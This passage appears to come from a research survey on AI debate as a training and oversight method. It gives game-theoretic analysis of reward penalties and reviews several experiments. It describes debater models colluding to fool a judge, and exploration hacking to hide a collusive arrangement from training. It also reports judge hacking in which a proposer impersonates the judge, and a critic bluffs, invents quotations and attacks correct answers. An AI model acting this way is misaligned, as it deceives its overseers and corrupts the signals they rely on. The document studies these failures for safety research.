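Arnesen and colleagues therefore adopted the linear reward, and the judge was four percentage points more accurate after full training than before. The comparison gives no sign that strict opposition made debaters more persuasive, since log-odds rewards, which are strictly opposed, did about as well as logarithmic rewards, which are not. However, each version had only one round of training, and a win rate doesn't show whether both debaters had learned to keep the judge undecided.

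More recent work has kept the rewards opposed. In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics with zero-sum rewards. Their judge chooses among three options, and they aren't sure those options have the right meanings for this kind of debate. Because the rewards are zero-sum, any reward the third option gives one debater must be subtracted from the other's. Kenton and colleagues use the linear vote share, and report that preliminary trials with draws did no better than training without a critic.

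## Penalties for length, format and drift from a reference model

Trainers rarely reward a language model only for winning. They often also penalize it for long answers, for output that their software can't parse, and for drifting away from the model it started as. Each player is penalized for its own text, so both gain if both reduce their penalties, and the game is no longer strictly competitive. If Alice and Bob write at the same time, the game still has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, though not the zero-sum game the trainer intended. If Bob writes after reading Alice's answer, this equivalence can fail.

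### Why both players gain from lower costs

A length penalty discourages padding and saves computation, and a format penalty keeps the output readable for the judge. Self-RedTeam, the red-teaming system of Liu and colleagues, combines several such terms. The attacker and the defender each gain a fixed amount for separating their private reasoning from their public answer in the required format, and lose the same amount if they don't. The attacker, which rewrites a harmful or benign request, also gains reward if the new prompt is still harmful or benign like the original, and loses reward if it isn't. Another penalty discourages both players from drifting from the starting model.

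Suppose each debater can pad its argument. Padding incurs a penalty of 0.05 and raises the debater's chance of winning by 0.1. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob doesn't pad | Bob pads |
|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't pad | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| Alice pads | 0.55, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Each debater does better by padding, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither padded. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the verdict is zero-sum.

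Economists study the same problem in contests, where players spend money to improve their chance of winning a prize. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) models contests in which each player's chance equals their share of the total spending. With two players, each spends a quarter of the prize's value at equilibrium and wins half the time, for an average net gain of a quarter of the prize. If both halved their spending, each would still win half the time, and their average net gain would rise to three eighths of the prize.

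### Simultaneous moves

Let c(a) be Alice's penalty for writing text a, and d(b) Bob's for writing text b. Alice earns r − c(a) and Bob earns 1 − r − d(b), so the sum varies with the penalties. Now add Bob's penalty to Alice's payoff and Alice's penalty to Bob's:

- Alice: r − c(a) + d(b)
- Bob: 1 − r − d(b) + c(a)

These payoffs add to 1. If the players write at the same time, neither can influence the amount added to their own payoff, so best replies and equilibria stay the same.

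In the running example, suppose a sound answer costs Alice 0.04, because it takes longer to write, and a check costs Bob 0.1.

| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Alice's after transfer | Bob's after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer, Bob checks | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Sound answer, Bob bluffs | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Flawed answer, Bob checks | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
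| Flawed answer, Bob bluffs | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With or without the transfer, Alice gives a sound answer half the time at equilibrium and Bob checks in 23% of debates. In the game the trainer intended, where only the verdict counts, Alice gives a sound answer 67% of the time and Bob checks in 17% of debates. The penalties raise the share of debates won by flawed answers from 21% to 30%. Bob's penalty causes the whole fall in sound answers. It has the same effect as the earlier bonus for bluffing, because only the 0.1 difference between checking and bluffing matters to him. Alice's penalty changes only how often Bob checks.

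This game is strategically zero-sum. Moulin and Vial (1978) introduced the term in *Strategically Zero-Sum Games* for games in which each player's full ranking of strategies, not just the best reply, matches that of a zero-sum game. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, restate a theorem of Moulin and Vial that makes this easy to check. Two games give the same rankings exactly when you can turn one into the other by multiplying payoffs by positive constants and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action.

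The resulting test uses two of Alice's actions and two of Bob's at a time, which gives a table with four cells. Each player's result is their payoff in the top left − top right − bottom left + bottom right. The game is strategically zero-sum if a single positive number γ makes Alice's result equal to −γ times Bob's for every such choice of actions. Penalties on a player's own action cancel. In the running example, the results are 0.6 for Alice and −0.6 for Bob, whether or not the trainer applies the penalties. In the Battle of the Sexes, both results are 3, so that game fails the test.

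The padding game passes the test because both results are 0. A strategically zero-sum game can therefore have an equilibrium that is worse for both players than another outcome. In *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) list the prisoner's dilemma among the games equivalent to zero-sum ones. They use the same kind of transfer to show that every contest in which each player bears their own costs is also equivalent to a zero-sum game.

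### What survives the penalties

The equilibria are those of a zero-sum game, so they remain interchangeable and linear programming can still find them. Hwang and Rey-Bellet also prove that if such a game has finitely many equilibria, it has only one.

The convergence proof of Anagnostides and colleagues for optimistic mirror descent covers strategically zero-sum games as well as zero-sum ones. It applies because the players' regrets still can't add up to less than zero. The transfer doesn't change those regrets, since an amount that depends only on the opponent's action cancels out of a player's regret.

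Some protection against collusion also remains. Moulin and Vial proved that a game is strategically zero-sum exactly when correlating the players' choices cannot improve on any completely mixed equilibrium, meaning one where both players use all their actions. So if Alice and Bob both received signals from a common random source, and each was free to ignore them, they could not both do better than at such an equilibrium. They would need a binding agreement or a long series of debates to share the savings from lower penalties.

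The payoff guarantees don't fully carry over to actual payoffs. Alice's equilibrium strategy guarantees her 0.63 after the transfer, but that figure adds Bob's penalty to her actual payoff. If Bob always checks, her actual payoff is 0.53 and his penalty is the other 0.1. Her actual payoff can also differ between equilibria, if the game has several, because Bob's penalty may be larger in one than in another.

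The transfer gives a better bound than the general one based on δ. Let v be the most that Alice can guarantee herself, net of her own penalties, and suppose Bob's penalties lie between 0 and D.

1. Adding Bob's penalty never lowers an entry in Alice's matrix, so the value of the transferred game is at least v.
2. Her equilibrium strategy guarantees that value in the transferred game.
3. Removing Bob's penalty again takes away at most D.

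Her strategy therefore guarantees at least v − D, however large her own penalties are. If each player's penalties range from 0 to 0.1, this argument bounds the loss at 0.1. Fitting a line of slope −1 gives δ = 0.1 and a weaker bound of 0.2.

### When Bob replies to Alice

In many debates, and in red-teaming, one player reads the other's text before writing. If Bob writes second, his length penalty depends on Alice's move even if the trainer penalises every word equally, because some answers take more words to refute.

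Suppose Alice can give a simple or a tricky answer, and Bob can reply with a brief or a full critique. Only the full critique has a penalty, of 0.001 per word, and it takes 50 words for the simple answer and 200 for the tricky one.

| Alice's answer | Bob's critique | Alice's chance of winning | Bob's penalty | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Brief | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Simple | Full | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
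| Tricky | Brief | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Tricky | Full | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Bob writes a full critique in both cases, so Alice wins with probability 0.5 if she gives the simple answer and 0.4 if she gives the tricky one, and she prefers the simple answer. If the trainer or a theorist makes the game constant-sum by adding Bob's penalty to her payoff, the simple answer is worth 0.55 and the tricky one 0.60, so she prefers the tricky one and the game has a different solution.

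No other choice of scales and transfers would make the game zero-sum. When Bob switches from a brief critique to a full one, he gains 0.05 on either answer, but Alice loses 0.1 on the simple answer and 0.25 on the tricky one. Her loss is 2 times his gain in the first case and 5 times in the second. The game isn't strategically zero-sum, because that would require the same ratio in both cases. Penalties on Alice's own answer don't cause this problem, because nothing Bob writes can change them.

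The order of play matters for safety as well as for the mathematics. Suppose we change the tricky answer so that a full critique takes 400 words and cuts Alice's chance of winning to 0.3. With no length penalty, Bob would write that critique and Alice would choose the simple answer. With the penalty, Bob would lose 0.4 for the critique's length and gain only 0.35 in his chance of winning, so he writes a brief one. Alice then wins with probability 0.65 by giving the tricky answer, compared with 0.5 for the simple one, because a full refutation is too long to be worth the penalty.

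Halving the penalty per word would cut the penalty for the critique to 0.2. Bob would then write it, and Alice would return to the simple answer. More generally, Bob won't point out a flaw if the penalty for explaining it is larger than what the explanation adds to his chance of winning. The penalty therefore discourages him from pointing out flaws that take a long time to explain, including those in the obfuscated arguments that already trouble debate researchers.

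The bound based on δ doesn't depend on the order of play. With penalties between 0 and 0.4, it allows the payoff that Alice's equilibrium strategy guarantees to be up to 0.4 below the value of the unpenalised game. The actual loss is 0.2, because that value is 0.5 and a critic who ignored the penalty would limit the tricky answer to 0.3.

### Drift from a reference model

The standard drift penalty compares the model in training, π, with a fixed reference model, μ, which is usually the starting model. For a text y the charge is

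τ log(π(y)/μ(y)),

where τ sets the strength. A text that the trained model writes ten times as often as the reference does costs 2.3τ. The average charge over the model's texts is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from μ.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give two reasons for such a penalty. A network that predicts human preferences is likely to be more accurate on texts like those it learned from, and a trainer may want to stay close to a model already known to be safe. They train a language model on a game in which two models answer the same prompt and a preference network estimates the probability P that a person would prefer the first answer. The first player's payoff is

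P − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ),

where π′ is the second player's model. The second player receives 1 minus this amount. Each player pays for its own drift and receives the other's penalty, so the game is constant-sum, and Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium.

A drift penalty depends on the whole strategy's probabilities as well as on the text, so expected payoffs are no longer linear in those probabilities and the affine theorem doesn't apply directly. The transfer still works because neither model is shown the other's answer, so neither can affect the other's drift. For the same reason, Munos and colleagues can leave the opponent's penalty out of the training update. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) penalises each player only for its own drift and proves that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium of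 the penalised game.

That equilibrium depends on the reference model. Suppose the only penalty on each player in the running example is a drift penalty with τ = 0.1, and the reference model gives sound answers half the time.

| Penalty | Share of Alice's answers that are sound | Share of debates in which Bob checks | Share of debates won by a flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 17% | 21% |
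| Drift, from a reference that checks half the time | 76% | 36% | 13% |
| Drift, from a reference that checks one time in ten | 54% | 19% | 29% |

A penalty for drift from a reference model makes Alice more honest if that model often checks, and less honest if it rarely checks.

Reducing τ brings the equilibrium closer to the intended one but weakens the guarantee on how fast the algorithm converges. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps of their algorithm, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current strategy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Bringing this bound down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 8 million at τ = 0.01.

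The learning rule studied in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) can circle a mixed equilibrium for ever. Adding a penalty for drift from a reference model makes play settle, but at a shifted equilibrium. Perolat, Munos and colleagues remove the shift by making that solution the new reference model and solving again, and they prove that repeating this leads to an equilibrium of the original game. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that gradually lowering the penalty's strength also works. Both methods suit a trainer who added the penalty to stabilise learning, but a trainer who added it to stay near a safe model would lose that protection, since the final strategy may be far from the starting one.

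### Paying each player the other's penalty

A trainer can carry out the transfer in the reward code by adding each player's penalty to the other player's reward. With simultaneous moves, this doesn't change how anyone should play. It makes the game exactly constant-sum, which restores the unique value and the security guarantee, but they now apply to the verdict adjusted for penalties. Part of a high guaranteed payoff for Alice might therefore come from Bob's penalties.

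With sequential moves, the payment changes behaviour. In the first version of the tricky-answer example, it would lead Alice to switch from the simple answer to the tricky one, because she would now earn 0.2 from Bob's long critique. The payment wouldn't help in the second version either, because Bob would still write a brief critique and Alice would earn 0.65 from the tricky answer, compared with 0.55 from the simple one.

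The same incentive would arise in red-teaming if the trainer rewarded the attacker for the defender's drift from its reference model. An attacker could then earn reward from prompts that cause drift, even if the defender's responses were harmless. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses this reward in sequential games with hidden information, but it periodically updates the reference strategy so that play converges to an equilibrium of the original game. The incentive then disappears in the limit, though it would remain if the reference were fixed.

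### Treating penalties as limits on strategies

Liu and colleagues interpret their format and revision terms as constraints. Both players must use the required format, the attacker must remain able to produce benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign requests. Within these constraints, the only payoff is the zero-sum score for harm and refusal. They treat the penalties in the training code as an approximation to the constraints. The approximation becomes exact as the penalties grow without bound, and its error is bounded when they are finite but large enough.

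A finite penalty can be enough to enforce a yes-or-no rule. If a player can always follow the format, and the penalty for breaking it exceeds the whole range of the other rewards, breaking it is never a best reply. Neither player incurs the penalty at equilibrium, and the equilibria are exactly those of the constrained game. In Self-RedTeam, a format reward larger than the harm and refusal rewards combined would be enough.

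This reasoning doesn't extend to penalties that increase gradually. Bob will add a word whenever he gains more from it than the penalty takes away, so a moderate penalty per word doesn't cap his length. A large enough one would leave him with only the critique that incurs no penalty. An unlimited drift penalty would hold both players to the reference model, so they would learn nothing. Liu and colleagues don't include their drift penalty, which has a strength of 0.01, among the constraints. Even at that strength, the total penalty needn't be small. If the trained model's log-probability exceeded the reference's by an average of 0.05 per token over 2,048 tokens, the longest text they allow, the penalty would be about 1.

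Constraints also narrow the guarantee. Liu and colleagues state that their safety theorem applies "verbatim" to the constrained game, against any attacker that respects the limits, but a real attacker may not respect them. The proof also relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt, and the limits exclude both strategies. For harmful prompts, the argument still works if the attacker reuses its best prompt only when it starts from a harmful request and the defender refuses only harmful prompts. But this assumes that the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and the attacker's training rewards it for blurring that difference.

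A hard cap on length, with no penalty per word, is a constraint that keeps the verdict game exactly zero-sum. The level of the cap still determines which answers win. With a cap of 200 words, Bob can fully rebut the simple answer but not the tricky one, which takes 400 words to rebut, so Alice gives the tricky answer and wins with probability 0.65. With a cap of 400 words, Bob can rebut both, and Alice's best choice is the simple answer.

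## Shared interests between debaters and errors of the judge

A debate can reward a flawed answer for two reasons. Alice and Bob may both want something besides the verdict, so they gain by working together even though the training code gives them rewards of r and 1 − r. Or they may be strictly opposed, but the judge sides with the wrong debater. A trainer can remove a shared interest by changing what the debaters want, but that doesn't correct a judge who finds long critiques convincing. In the training experiments of 2026, the failures came mostly from the judge's errors.

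### Opposed rewards and shared goals

Giving Bob a reward of 1 − r makes him Alice's opponent only if both have learned to care about the reward itself. Training favours any goal that leads to high reward, and several goals may do so equally well. Suppose the judge declares a winner by pressing one of two buttons, each of which sends a current down its own wire to a computer that records the win. Alice may learn to want the judge to press her button, and Bob may learn to want no current in Alice's wire. During training, exactly one of them gets what they want. But if someone cut Alice's wire and the judge then pressed her button, both would be satisfied. Two capable agents with these goals might therefore cooperate to persuade the judge to cut the wire.

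If each agent scores a satisfied goal as 1 and an unsatisfied one as 0, the outcomes in training are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie on a line of slope −1. Cutting the wire adds the outcome (1, 1). The best downward-sloping line then has a residual of δ = 0.5, which is no better than a flat line, so the goals are not opposed over all three outcomes. A trainer who examined the reward code and the logged debates would find nothing wrong.

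Debaters can also share an interest because their beliefs differ. Suppose Alice and Bob each want only to win, but they disagree about a fact that the judge could look up. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the fact favours their own side, so each expects to win with probability 0.8 if they persuade the judge to let it settle the debate. The affine theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both players assign the same probabilities to outcomes. The problem is smaller when the debaters are copies of one model, since copies are likely to share both their beliefs and what they count as winning.

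One answer to the wire example is that the problem isn't specific to debate. A single agent trained for a judge's approval could also learn to care about buttons and wires, so developers need something other than opposed rewards to ensure that an agent seeks only to be chosen as the winner and uses only words to do so. Developers who rely on Bob to stop Alice from tampering with the equipment have already made a mistake. On this view, opposed rewards serve only to stop the debaters from talking the judge into rewarding them both and to give each a reason to expose the other's manipulation.

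This answer is reasonable, but it assumes what one might hope to conclude from the zero-sum model. In the model, debaters care about the verdict, but opposed rewards alone don't guarantee that training will produce such debaters.

### Whether training would expose a deal

Debaters that do care about reward might still settle into an arrangement in which neither exposes the other. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for debate. Elasky and colleagues point out that it depends on assumptions about exploration, among other things. The reasoning is that a debater that deliberately leaves a flaw unmentioned could earn more by mentioning it. If developers can verify that no untried strategy would earn either debater much more, they have evidence against this kind of collusion.

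In the running example, suppose Alice always gives a flawed answer and Bob always bluffs. Bob wins 30% of these debates, but he would win 70% if he checked. Training would reinforce checking if he tried it often enough, and the arrangement would end.

The weak point is the assumption that Bob checks often enough. If he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of checking in each debate, he has a 63% chance of checking at least once in 10,000 debates. But a model could deliberately avoid checking during training to preserve the arrangement, which is called exploration hacking. If it had only a 1 in 10 million chance of checking in each debate, the chance of at least one check in 10,000 debates would fall to 0.1%. Developers don't yet have a proven way to guarantee that a model has explored enough.

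Exploration also exposes only those arrangements that reduce someone's reward. Bob loses no reward by staying silent if the judge wouldn't understand the flaw, if the length penalty for explaining it exceeds what he would gain, or if the judge is itself a model that colludes with the debaters and rewards his silence. A judge with narrower abilities than the debaters might be less able to collude, but it would also be easier to fool.

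In describing their debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. They start with models that they think aren't misaligned enough to collude, and aim to train them so that no small step towards collusion benefits them. That is a plausible defence early in training, but it offers little reassurance about a model that already shares a goal with its opponent and knows how to hide it.

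### Agents with a small interest in the answer

How much does a small shared interest matter if the debaters reason perfectly? Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses agents who know the truth and want mainly to be selected by a human, but also care slightly whether the human ends up with the right answer. An agent's payoff is

I + εU,

where I is 1 if the human selects that agent and 0 otherwise, and U is 1 if the human's answer is right and 0 otherwise. If ε is negative, the agent would rather the human were wrong.

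With two possible answers, the game works as follows.

1. The agents answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers.
2. If they all agree, the human accepts their answer and selects one of them at random.
3. If they disagree, each agent presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds. One piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the false answer, or 1 + λ to the score of the true one.
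4. The human accepts the answer with the higher score and selects at random one of the agents who gave it.

Suppose λ is small and positive, so the truth is slightly easier to support, and let ε = −0.1. When one agent supports each answer, the truth eventually wins. With two agents, the second agent's payoffs are as follows.

| First agent's answer | Second agent tells the truth | Second agent lies |
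|---|---|---|
| True | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| False | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second agent tells the truth whether or not the first one does. The first agent can foresee this, so it expects 0.4 from telling the truth and −0.1 from lying. Both therefore tell the truth, although each would earn 0.5 if they lied together. Lying together would raise their combined payoff by 0.2, which equals the cap of 2δ on joint gains, since δ is 0.1 here. Neither can trust the other to go along with the lie, because an agent that betrays a liar is certain to be selected.

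With three agents, the answer with two supporters wins, because a small λ can't make up for the missing third of the evidence. The last agent now has the following payoffs.

| Earlier answers | Third agent tells the truth | Third agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| One true, one false | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both false | 0 | 0.33 |

When the earlier agents disagree, the third has an even chance of being selected whichever side it joins, so its slight preference for a wrong answer leads it to lie. If the first agent has told the truth, the second therefore earns 0.5 by lying and 0.23 by telling the truth. If the first has lied, the second earns 0.33 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. The first agent can expect both others to lie whatever it does, so it lies too.

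Sornwanee proves that this pattern continues. With these signs and small enough λ and ε, the agents all tell the truth when their number is even and all lie when it is odd. If the signs are reversed, so that the agents slightly prefer a right answer but the false one is easier to support, they all tell the truth when their number is odd and all lie when it is even.

In the reversed case, two agents lie if the false answer is easier to support, even though both would rather the human were right. The outcome with two agents depends on the sign of λ, which describes how the human responds to evidence. With three agents, it depends on the sign of ε, their shared interest, and the human's slight bias doesn't matter. In this model, two-player debate is therefore fairly robust to a small shared interest, but not to a judge biased towards falsehood. With λ positive, two agents would start lying together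 only if a wrong answer were worth more than half as much to each as being selected.

The three-agent result depends on an exact tie in the last agent's chance of selection, and real debaters are unlikely to face such a tie or to reason backwards so reliably. The model also assumes that agents can always find new evidence for a false answer, and that the human ignores that the agents chose which evidence to present. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about adding a third debater to a protocol designed for two.

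### Google DeepMind's debate experiment

The most informative evidence on the judge's errors comes from an experiment that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a judge decides whether her final answer is right. Apart from penalties for length and format, the debaters' rewards are the vote shares r and 1 − r. Both debaters are the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The debating model starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes it.

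The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the same judge scored her solution without hearing from a critic. In the other, she earned reward for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. Otherwise, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
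|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. The table pools three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, but includes only one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.9%, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

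Debate's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak and she didn't develop the same tricks. This matters for tasks without known answers, where a trainer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

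Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. The usual prompt told him to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By late training he rarely did, and he behaved the same way under a prompt that told him to attack. A concession helps Alice win, so the reward of 1 − r discouraged it even when she was right. Some of his objections identified steps she had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues also report that he used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject her solution.

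In preliminary runs without a limit on critique length, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Accuracy collapsed during training. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty, prevented this.

Imperfect opposition between the debaters can't explain the collapse. Training without a word limit involved no length penalty, so the rewards were closer to a constant sum than in the main experiment, yet the results were much worse. The word limit improved training, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

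### When a zero-sum game teaches nothing

This can happen in the running example if Bob has a third option, a long and forceful critique that leaves Alice with a 5% chance of winning whether her answer is sound or flawed.

| | Bob checks | Bob bluffs | Bob writes a long critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's answer is sound | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Alice's answer is flawed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

Bob still earns 1 − r, so the game is constant-sum and has a value of 0.05. Bob always writes the long critique, and Alice can earn at most 0.05, no matter how often her answers are sound. All the guarantees of the zero-sum model hold, but every mixture of sound and flawed answers is now an equilibrium strategy for Alice.

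Alice would still have a reason to be honest if the judge kept even a slight preference for sound answers. If, after a long critique, the judge accepted 6% of her sound answers and 4% of her flawed ones, she would always prefer to give a sound one. But the difference would be hard to learn from, because detecting it would take about 20 times as many debates as detecting the difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 50%.

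This may explain a surprising result of Wells and colleagues, whose rewards were also zero-sum. During training, their judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic attacked every solution in harsh language. The proposer's accuracy rose nonetheless, perhaps because correct solutions were still more likely to be accepted than incorrect ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

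Kenton and colleagues point out that the debaters in that experiment had found the problems fairly easy from the start, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. In both experiments, the critic had either the last word or the only chance to reply, and its reward gave it no reason to admit that a solution was correct.

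If the critic's bluffing comes from the judge's weaknesses, it should change when the judge changes, even if the rewards stay the same, and in both experiments it did. When Wells and colleagues replaced their weak judge with one as capable as the debaters, wrongful rejections still increased, but more slowly and less severely. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, its verdicts got worse faster and Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to Bob made up for part of this loss, though a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

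Whether Bob's dishonesty matters depends on what the developer intends to use. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they compare Bob to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case available, even for a guilty client. On that view, Bob's bluffing is acceptable as long as Alice's answers improve. But the same model plays both roles, so training Bob to bluff also trains the model that will serve users. The accuracy figures don't show whether that model bluffs to users too.

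### Evidence that separates the two failures

Several smaller experiments by Kenton and colleagues help distinguish a shared interest from a bad judge. In one pair, they trained only Bob, using the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob had an incentive to be honest in both cases and evidently could tell right solutions from wrong ones. The difficulty was getting the judge to accept the truth, either because its votes were too noisy to learn from or because it rarely changed its verdict.

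Another experiment comes closer to testing collusion. The researchers weakened the judge, then prompted Alice to give a wrong final answer and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, which meant defending Alice when she was wrong and attacking her when she was right. At first, both largely complied, and Bob sometimes conceded to plainly flawed mathematics.

Training on rewards of r and 1 − r overrode Alice's prompt. She learned to solve the problems properly, and her peak accuracy roughly matched that of debates with ordinary prompts. Bob kept inventing errors, which his reward didn't discourage, and this made the judge's verdicts worse. Opposed rewards can therefore stop debaters from sharing an aim that came from a prompt. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

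The preliminary runs with draws did no better than training with the judge alone, and neither did runs with a fixed model as the critic. A shared interest could explain the first result only if the debaters' payoffs added up to a different total in a draw than in a win. A fixed critic doesn't learn from its reward, so training can't have taught it to cooperate with Alice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Alice and Bob need to learn together.

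That conclusion isn't settled. Gould and colleagues ran an experiment in which they selected the best of many sampled responses instead of training the models. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well as the proposer added little. Selection can find only behaviour that a model already produces fairly often, so it may miss strategies that a critic would learn over a long training run. If a fixed critic does turn out to work as well as a trained one, much of the benefit of debate comes from having a critique at all, and exactly opposed rewards matter less than the theory suggests.

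### Debate without training

Elasky and colleagues measured that benefit directly by having a judge label answers as right or wrong, without training any model on the results. The critic could agree with the proposer. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, three on programming problems and two on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right and wrong answers.

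They also recorded how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves rather than summarising what the debaters wrote.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
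| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked less once they had a critic to rely on. The gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, but remained statistically significant. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these explanations from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in a June 2026 update that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

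The possibility of a joint win can't account for the two failures, because no model learned from these payoffs, but it could cause trouble if one did. Suppose Alice gives a flawed answer. If Bob checks it and objects, the judge sides with him 70% of the time, as in the running example. If he endorses it, suppose the judge accepts it 90% of the time, in which case both debaters win. Bob's expected payoff is then 0.9 for hiding the flaw and 0.7 for exposing it, and Alice also prefers him to hide it. The same rule would let Bob honestly endorse a sound answer, whereas a payoff of 1 − r discourages him from doing so. A trainer who wants critics to admit when an answer is right may therefore have to accept that the debaters share some interest in getting flawed answers approved.

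Almost all the benefit in the successful pairs came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the improvement was in rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because a judge who accepts wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

### Prover-estimator debate

Obfuscated arguments can defeat the critic even when the rewards are opposed and the judge makes no mistakes. If Alice splits a false claim into many smaller ones and neither debater can tell which is false, Bob has to guess which one to attack and will probably pick a true one.

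Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this problem. The current version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), corrects an error in the main theorem. Alice, the prover, makes claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. She earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
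2. Alice splits the question into a few smaller claims. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true.
3. Alice states whether Bob's previous probability was too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
4. A random draw from Bob's new distribution determines which smaller claims count as true, and these imply an answer, 1 or 0, to the previous question. Alice earns her call times the difference between this answer and Bob's previous probability.
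5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats for that claim.
6. In the final round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

The reward at stake grows by a fixed factor, ρ, each round. If Alice's rewards total R, Bob receives −R. The game is therefore zero-sum at every outcome, although the two roles are quite different and the game's value need not be zero.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob states that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice must now find an error in these probabilities. If she picks a claim at random and calls Bob's estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Bob no longer has to know which claim is false, as long as he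 is honest about how uncertain he is.

This defence can also defeat some true arguments. If a conclusion depends on all ten claims being true, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that an honest prover can find a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρe of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten claims has ρ = 10. If two thirds of studies favour a drug and the question is what most studies find, ρ is 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments on average, whether they are true or false.

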